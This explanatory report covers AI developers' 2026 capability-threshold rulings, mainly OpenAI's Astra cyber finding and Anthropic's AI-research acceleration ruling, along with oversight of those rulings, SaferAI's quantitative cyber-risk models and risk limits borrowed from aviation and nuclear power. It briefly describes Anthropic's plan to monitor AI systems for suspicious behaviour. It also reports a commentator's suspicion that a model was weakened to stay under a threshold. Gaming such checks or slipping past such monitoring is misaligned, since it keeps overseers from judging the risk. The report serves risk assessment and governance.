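On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company based this on strong results in preliminary coding and hacking tests, and stressed that it had not yet classified the model. OpenAI nevertheless tightened its controls at once by isolating test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, strengthening protection of the weights, and pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

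OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Acting early made sense because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still being developed. If the company had waited for the final ruling, its staff would have been running a Critical model without those safeguards.

More detailed evidence is public for a related model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA reports that OpenAI rated it Critical on 5 November, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and released it only to vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. It had also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

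Those numbers are strong evidence that the model can find new flaws in software that specialists have examined for decades. They are weaker evidence that it meets the rest of the Critical definition, which requires the model to work without human direction. "Helped to develop" could describe a model that did nearly everything or one that needed an expert to guide it.

### Anthropic's ruling on AI research

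Unlike the others, Anthropic's November 2026 ruling rests on models the company expects to have rather than on a model it has tested. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic announced the ruling in its prospectus, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the prospectus with Anthropic's other statements.

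| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Leading indicators point to a speed-up of less than 2 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant speed-up until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model exceeds it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
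| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's rate of progress. A model could meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the system card says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. The company can also meet the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI to help double its rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier rate. The policy also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

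Suppose the baseline is 10 points a year on some index of capability, so doubling it means 20 points a year. If Anthropic is gaining 19 points a year with its current model and expects to gain 22 with its next models, it has not yet met the threshold but forecasts that it will.

Letting a forecast count makes sense because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. The prospectus calls such evidence "lagging indicators", and Anthropic admitted in its first amendment that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. Google had already acted on a similar forecast in 2025, according to its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Newman and colleagues quote. The model had triggered an early-warning alert for cyberattacks, and Google thought that revised versions might reach the dangerous level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

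Anthropic's rate of progress had already nearly doubled. METR, which studied the company's internal data, estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Estimates had risen as newer models were added to the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives earlier estimates of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card in September and about 1.7 from the later Haiku 5.5 card.

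The ruling also depends on what caused the speed-up. For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic found an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the bend in the curve. It ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it credited the gain to human research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by November, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

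In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes doubling progress from doubling productivity. The two can differ because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

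thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 itself had met the threshold. He cites an estimate of 1.88 for the rate of progress, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, in which 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. On those figures, "not yet" is the better guess, but nobody could call the threshold ruled out. By the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, roughly one chance in three would have been enough for a precautionary "yes".

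Anthropic has a partial defence, because the system card's test is only whether use of this model doubles the company's progress, not how fast the company is progressing overall. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the rate to about 1.7 times. thezvi also suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the model at AI research to keep it below 2, because an earlier version that METR tested was stronger at it. That is possible, but the difference in strength doesn't show why the versions differ.

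### What the ruling triggers

The policy does not make Anthropic stop. Zinner describes what it plans instead:

- The company would record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff as well as by AI systems. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
- It would carry out ambitious security research, and test systematically whether its models are aligned, partly by examining their internal workings.
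- Its own testers would become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to find flaws.

The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi likewise takes the original prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but won't slow down alone.

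As of 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its ruling. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report by the Chinese site DoNews on the first amendment, says the company had also been considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. The filing does not identify the future models, or predict how large a speed-up they will bring or when.

### Who decides and who checks

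In all these cases the developer wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and decided whether the threshold had been crossed. Newman and colleagues object that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", and point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique posted on LessWrong, similarly objects that under Anthropic's newer policy the company promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one.

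The companies have a financial interest in the outcome. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a price range for a share offering of up to $64.4 billion on the day it declared its AI research threshold met. Companies can also have a reason to disclose that a threshold has been crossed, since investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out. This may help explain why Anthropic's decision appeared in its prospectus, while Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

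Developers can reply that they have often treated a threshold as crossed when it was inconvenient for them, as with Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. But they released all three, so these decisions show that a company will accept more safeguards and provide little evidence about whether it would decide the same way if that meant giving up the product.

Companies also respond by letting outsiders check their models. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to overlook a capability, but testers can assess only what they have the time and access to test. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain about that judgment.

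A deeper check resembles an audit. METR worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training information, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one product of this work, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by July. Anthropic changed its position within days of the review's publication, but it had begun to revise the prospectus before then, so the dates alone don't establish that METR prompted the change.

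Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions and disclose which redactions mattered. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November ruling is based on.

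Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also promises a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy. Anthropic has separately committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and McCandlish argues that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

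More access would improve the evidence but not change who decides. METR and embedded evaluators can disagree with a ruling but cannot overturn it. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as test against them. They doubt that industry groups count as independent when the leading developers fund nearly all their work. A public regulator could also address McCandlish's objection. Drug regulators routinely read trade secrets without publishing them, and they can refuse to approve a drug.

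## Turning a risk model into numbers

A company can correctly determine that its model has crossed a capability threshold without knowing how much harm to expect. To estimate the harm, assessors have to put numbers on a risk model. They estimate how often people would attempt the harmful act, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. They make these estimates once for a world without AI and again for a world in which attackers have a model with a given test score.

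SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to turn a risk model into numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, which was developed mainly on cyberattacks.

### Four factors

For deliberate misuse, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

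Most attacks have several steps that all have to succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Each step's probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before it.

The following example uses invented numbers for attacks on hospitals.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 6 |
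| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then reaching the records server | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then locking the records | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 30 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The model's marginal risk here is $40 million a year. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can change it and recalculate the total. For instance, if better backups halved the damage from each attack, the total with the model would be $30 million.

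The calculation assumes that every attacker can use the model without restriction. SaferAI makes the same assumption but suggests that later versions could include the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If only a quarter of the attackers got past them, the model would add $10 million instead of $40 million.

The result is an expected value, so it can be the same for frequent small losses and a rare disaster. SaferAI measures cyber harm in dollars, so injuries to patients count only if someone assigns them a dollar value.

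### A range instead of a single number

Suppose the analysts aren't sure what a successful attack costs. Their best guess is still $2 million, but they think it could be as little as $0.5 million or as much as $12 million. Thirty attacks would then cost between $15 million and $360 million.

The average is no longer $60 million, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, a curve with the mean

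mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

This gives about $3.4 million per attack, or $103 million a year. Multiplying the best guesses instead would have underestimated the expected damage by about 40%.

This arithmetic is enough when only one input is uncertain. If the number of attempts and the chance of each step are also uncertain, multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together gives a range too wide to be useful, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer instead picks a value for each input, choosing more plausible values more often, and calculates the total. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often each total comes up. Even with only the cost uncertain, a simulation would show about a 45% chance that the expected damage is more than $100 million a year, which can't be read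 from the best guess or the range.

In each repetition, SaferAI takes all the inputs from the same expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Combining that expert's estimate of the number of attackers with a sceptic's estimate of the damage per attack would make the two experts seem closer in their views than they are.

The resulting spread represents the experts' uncertainty about the yearly average and excludes chance variation from year to year. SaferAI acknowledges that its method probably underestimates total risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the harm, and recommends modelling those losses separately.

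### SaferAI's six steps

Most of the work goes into finding numbers to put in the formula. SaferAI divides this work into six steps.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack method gave 560 possible cyber scenarios. SaferAI reduced these to nine, favouring attacks that are realistic, have been common in the past and seem likely to benefit from AI.
2. **Build a risk model for each scenario.** The analysts divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They keep only tactics whose failure would stop the attack.
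3. **Estimate the baseline.** Records of past attacks supply most of the numbers for a world where AI gives attackers little or no help. A cybersecurity specialist reviews each model.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** These are measurements of an AI system that provide indirect evidence about a factor in the formula.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model that reached a given level on the indicator.
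6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the total.

The baseline is uncertain because nobody has good figures for how often each step of an attack succeeds. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks.

### Key risk indicators

The fourth step connects the risk model to AI testing. An indicator could be a benchmark score, the result of an uplift trial or red-teaming exercise, or a set of incident reports. SaferAI chose benchmarks because they take few resources to run and allow comparisons between models. An uplift trial measures more directly how much AI helps people cause harm, but its result applies only to the models tested and soon goes out of date.

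SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, each with a "first solve time", which is how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug-bounty programmes. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

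The experts see a task instead of a percentage score, and assume it is the hardest one the model can reliably solve, which SaferAI defines as succeeding more than nine times in ten. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this model could lock the hospital's records. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a table that converts test results into probabilities. When a new model comes out, analysts can look up its level in the table without assembling the experts again.

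Once models can solve every task in the benchmark, the table has no higher level to look up. Models also don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so someone has to decide which level fits a model that passes a hard task and fails an easier one. And if evaluators under-elicit a model, every factor that depends on its score will be too low. SaferAI expects that this error could outweigh all the other uncertainties in a large risk model.

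The two benchmarks also don't test social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access. For steps such as writing a convincing email, the experts therefore had to guess from a model's skill at technical puzzles.

### How experts give their estimates

SaferAI relies on expert elicitation because no data connect a Cybench score with the number of hospitals attacked. Nuclear plant analysts have long done the same for accidents too rare to estimate from past records.

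SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. For each question, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. An expert might say that the chance of locking the records is between 30% and 70%, most likely 45%, and be 80% sure of the range. Asking for the extremes and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

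The experts first answer alone. They then compare answers and reasons in a discussion led by someone experienced in forecasting, and answer again alone. The discussion lets them clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. The analysts combine the second set of answers mathematically.

### A pilot with five tasks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes a small pilot in which SaferAI tried this. The pilot covered one step, developing and deploying malware, in one scenario where a criminal group attacks a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

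The researchers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of the eleven couldn't attend, and two left halfway through the two-hour online workshop. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The table gives the final estimates of the five experts whose answers cover all the tasks.

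| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The groups nearly agreed about a weak model but disagreed widely about a strong one. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the hardest tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals would know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues summarise the estimates for a model that can solve all of Cybench as 40% to 65%, which is narrower than the range of individual answers.

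The disagreement matters because the formula multiplies the estimates together. The last step in the hospital example also has a baseline of 25%. The expected damage would be about $46 million a year with group B's answer for the hardest task and $86 million with group A's average.

The five opinions in the table are also probably not independent. Before discussing the hardest task, the members of group A wrote down 65%, 70% and 75%, and the members of group B wrote 37% and 38%. But each group had already discussed four earlier tasks together. One member of group B noted that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. The averages might have been different if the members had been grouped differently.

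Two members of group A gave a lower estimate for the two-hour task than for the 42-minute one. One of them explained that the longer task was tedious rather than creative. A task can take people a long time without showing much about whether a model would help a criminal.

Some of the pilot's problems were easy to fix. The experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve a task every time or only once. The later studies specified more of these details and gave people weeks instead of minutes. But better wording would not remove group B's doubt about capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers concluded that building more of these tasks wouldn't help, but that uplift trials and other tests closer to real attacks would.

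### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to top state hackers stealing secrets. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of capability. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model in place of the experts.

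The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best model solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

- Expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, and higher still for the hypothetical model.
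- AI didn't consistently help either beginners or experts more.
- None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.
- Within an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

The factors' effects multiply rather than add. In the hospital example, raising only the number of attempts adds $10 million and raising only the chance that the last step succeeds adds $20 million, but raising both adds $40 million. SaferAI therefore compares the logarithms of the proportional increases, which do add up. Attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 2, so on this scale attempts account for 37% of the change and the chance of success for 63%.

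The largest increase at the 2025 level was in amateur phishing. This is plausible because language models write good emails, but the two benchmarks are least relevant to phishing. The estimate depended much more on the language model's general knowledge of phishing than on any test result.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers also attributed the fall to the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline for damage is the lopsided range from the hospital example, $0.5 million to $12 million with a best guess of $2 million, and the estimate with AI is $1 million to $3 million. The mean falls from $3.4 million to $2 million, an apparent drop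 of about 40%, even if the best guess is still $2 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they offer as a starting point for criticism. They consider the numbers more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. But the artificial drop affects comparisons too. A defender who ranked the scenarios by how much AI increased the risk in each would put espionage near the bottom, partly because of how a language model produces its ranges.

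SaferAI also left out improvements in defences, reasoning that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. If hospitals used AI to repair their software, the real increase could be smaller than the estimate. The nine results also don't add up to a total for cybercrime, because each scenario had to be narrow enough to estimate.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI used language models because the nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five security specialists, such as an experienced "red team" leader who attacks companies with their permission. For each question, the model analysed the benchmark task, estimated the effect on the attack and gave its reasons. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

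The ransomware scenario, which both people and the language model estimated, allows a comparison.

| | Language model compared with the human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of actors and attempts, and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread of answers | Narrower |
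| Effect of harder tasks | Risk sometimes fell as the tasks got harder |

The language model and the experts can agree closely on the probabilities and still reach very different totals. Unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, the other factors have no upper limit, and differences in them multiply. If the language model's figures for actors, attempts and damage were each 70% lower than the experts', the experts' total would be about 37 times as high, even with identical probabilities.

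The human answers can't be assumed correct either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

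If the human experts were more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. If the language model was more accurate, the human experts' ransomware estimate is too high. The comparison shows that the choice of estimator can matter more than the difference between two generations of AI, but it can't show which estimator was more accurate.

### Coarse bands and risk matrices

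An assessor who finds this much detail unconvincing can use fewer factors and rougher numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues, who search for hazards by aspects of the system, suggest a formula with three factors, which Murray and colleagues quote in their survey of earlier methods:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

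If a dangerous capability exists with probability 0.9, someone misuses it with probability 0.2, and misuse leads to harm with probability 0.05, multiplying the three gives 0.009, or a little under 1%. The assessor reports a band that contains this number, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", rather than the number itself. Each band covers about an order of magnitude. A risk matrix then combines the likelihood band with a severity band to give a risk level. Wisakanto and colleagues use ten risk levels, with severities from marginal to globally catastrophic. A much smaller, invented matrix shows the principle.

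| Chance in a year | Damage under $10 million | $10 million to $100 million | Over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1 in 100 | Low | Low | Medium |

Bands make agreement easier, because two assessors who put a probability at 0.4% and 0.9% can both accept "under 1 in 100". But the hospital example would land in the same cell at $20 million and at $60 million, so the matrix would not show that a new model had tripled the damage. At the edge of a band, a small change, such as from 0.9% to 1.1%, can raise the risk by a whole level.

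The two formulas also suit different dangers. The three-factor formula gives the chance that an event happens at least once, which is useful for a single catastrophe. Ransomware attacks happen many times a year, so that chance is close to 100% with or without AI. SaferAI's formula estimates the number of attacks, so it can show an increase from ten a year to thirty.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 University of California, Berkeley white paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, argues for Bayesian networks instead of ratings such as high, medium and low. It argues that such ratings depend on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to track small changes in what AI can do.

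A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a set of possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the variables that point to it. This lets analysts include causes that affect several steps at once.

Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps with probability 0.8, while the rest are unskilled and complete each with probability 0.2. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds half the time, which suggests that both succeed 25% of the time. The correct figure is 34%, because the attackers who complete the first step are mostly the skilled ones:

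0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

A network with a variable for skill gets this right automatically. SaferAI's experts could also get it right by estimating the second step only for attackers who completed the first, whose chance of completing the second is 68%, but they would have to make that adjustment in their heads.

Analysts can also use a network to reason backward from an event to its likely causes. If the hospital sees that an intruder has completed the first step, the probability that the intruder is skilled rises from 50% to 80%. Analysts can use the same reasoning to ask which combination of events would most probably lead to a disaster, or which defence would reduce the risk most.

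Analysts can gradually replace expert opinion with evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. If an expert puts a success rate at 30% and the analysts give that estimate the weight of ten cases, it counts as three successes in ten. If investigators then record 12 successes in 20 real attempts, the new estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

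Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation can be used together, although the white paper presents Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative that typically needs established historical data. SaferAI built its scenarios as Bayesian networks and ran Monte Carlo simulations on them using experts' ranges. Its networks are much simplified. Each step depends only on the step before it and a benchmark score, and the number of attackers doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, though it probably would in reality. SaferAI says its networks can estimate the overall chance of success but can't answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is given another.

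The main argument against a fuller network is that it would need many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues concede that the data may be insufficient, that experts often disagree, and that someone must keep revising both the structure and the numbers. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. They expect researchers to begin with small networks that each answer a narrow question.

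### Estimating severity without a model

Analysts can also put a number on a risk without modeling it step by step. In a 2026 Delphi survey at MIT, experts estimated the severity of AI risks directly.

Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates an outcome as a whole can draw on knowledge of many possible routes to it, including routes that no diagram would contain. Dividing the question makes each part easier to answer but leaves some routes out. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, in which case their combined estimate describes no attack that could really happen. Experts can also directly estimate slow and diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption, for which SaferAI does not claim that its method works.

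A direct estimate, such as a single severity rating, is hard to use for anything except setting priorities. If one expert calls a risk catastrophic and another calls it moderate, a step-by-step risk model can show whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the AI model's skill or the damage, but the ratings alone can't. A developer also can't work out from a direct estimate how much a better test score or a new safeguard would change it.

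### False precision

A figure such as $60 million a year looks more certain than the guesses behind it. The people who made the guesses know how weak they were, but a minister or company director who sees the figure in a summary may not. Multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable, and running a simulation thousands of times adds no evidence about hospitals or attackers.

SaferAI replies that numbers are easier to correct than words. Almost any result can seem to confirm a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from ransomware, but an assessor who predicts a tenfold increase has to look for the mistake if losses stay flat. Disagreements are also easier to see in numbers. In the pilot, both groups could have agreed that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would give criminals "meaningful" help, the word OpenAI uses in its threshold, even though one group's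 estimate was 38% and the other's was about 72%.

The reply is convincing about the individual steps, but less convincing about the total. Suppose analysts predict that damage to hospitals will rise from $20 million to $60 million, but it rises only to $30 million. The prediction may have been wrong, hospitals may have improved their defences, or attackers may not have used the model much. SaferAI admits that AI capabilities and cybercrime are both changing so fast that it is hard to attribute a trend to any particular level of capability. An uplift trial of a single step would be a clearer test, because researchers could compare its result directly with the experts' prediction.

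Ranges address part of the objection, as long as readers see them. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates were so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the values their answers implied. The mean can be the right figure for a decision that has to allow for very large losses, but readers who see only the mean get a poor picture of what the experts thought most likely.

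### What SaferAI has validated

The method paper's abstract describes the method as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks, but the checks that SaferAI had reported by December 2025 are more modest. Applying the method nine times shows that people can carry it out, but not that its results are correct.

- **Baseline review.** SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of its expert reviewers, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a good test, but it involved one person and one scenario.
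- **Consistency of the language model.** Its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when SaferAI described the same AI systems by their Cybench results and then by their BountyBench results. It also responded sensibly to changes in the attackers' skill and the target's defences.
- **Agreement with people.** The language model's estimates followed those of one of two groups of human experts closely, and were lower than the human estimates of total risk in the ransomware scenario.

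These checks could reveal careless or erratic estimates but, as SaferAI acknowledges, not an error that the experts and the language model share. Nobody had yet compared the predicted damage with real damage or thoroughly tested the method outside cybersecurity.

Jackson and colleagues recommend testing whether a risk model, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. One incident that could be used is a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before uplift trials begin, so that it can't adjust them afterwards. It also predicts that once models can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. Security companies could check this without a trial, but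 some gangs have been switching to only stealing data for unrelated reasons, which complicates the test.

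## How much risk is acceptable

Suppose everyone agreed that releasing the flaw-finding model would add $40 million a year to the damage from attacks on hospitals. The developer still couldn't tell from this figure alone whether to release it, because somebody has to decide how much added damage is too much.

An organisation's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. Its risk acceptance criteria are the conditions under which it will accept a risk. A risk threshold is a criterion that states a limit as a probability and severity of harm, such as "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an attack that harms 500 patients". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that usage varies and that some standards call the threshold itself a "tolerance". Acceptance criteria don't have to include numbers. A regulator might accept a risk because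 the operator uses the best available technology, or because the people exposed have consented. Capability thresholds are acceptance criteria too, although most don't give a probability of harm.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have had numerical limits for decades, but the numbers count different things.

| Limit | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 1 in a billion | One kind of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | Each flight-hour |
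| UK nuclear, 1 in 10,000 | The death of an individual member of the public. A higher risk is "unacceptable" | Each year of a plant's operation |
| UK nuclear, 1 in a million | The same death. A lower risk is "broadly acceptable" | Each year of a plant's operation |

The aviation figure comes from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. It doesn't mean that an aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing in any hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the industry arrived at it. Aircraft systems, as opposed to other causes, accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight-hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that, so they aimed for less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance among them:

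(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

If all aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total, a failure whose rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of happening at least once. This fits European guidance, summarised by the training company Sassofia (2024), under which such a failure is not expected during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type.

The nuclear figures apply to the risk to one person, such as someone living near the plant. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of the 2006 edition, explains that the regulator's figures are targets unless explicitly marked as legal limits.

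A limit on individual risk doesn't rule out disasters. If a plant had a one in a million chance each year of an accident that killed everyone in a town of 50,000, each resident's risk would be at the "broadly acceptable" level. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold rise in deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for 100 people, and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

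Regulators disagree much more about the acceptable risk of disasters that kill many people than about the acceptable risk of individual deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Other industries therefore have no single safety standard that AI regulators could copy.

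### Why AI can't simply borrow the numbers

The aviation calculation starts from an observed accident rate. Manufacturers can also use records of similar equipment to show that they meet the limit, as the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) describes. Nobody can do the same for a frontier model, because there are few past incidents to count, each model differs from the last, and people use the same model for thousands of purposes.

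OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a workshop where some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed limits for it. That is a good reason to start the discussion early, but it doesn't provide the missing data. Reactor designers could also at least test pumps and valves separately.

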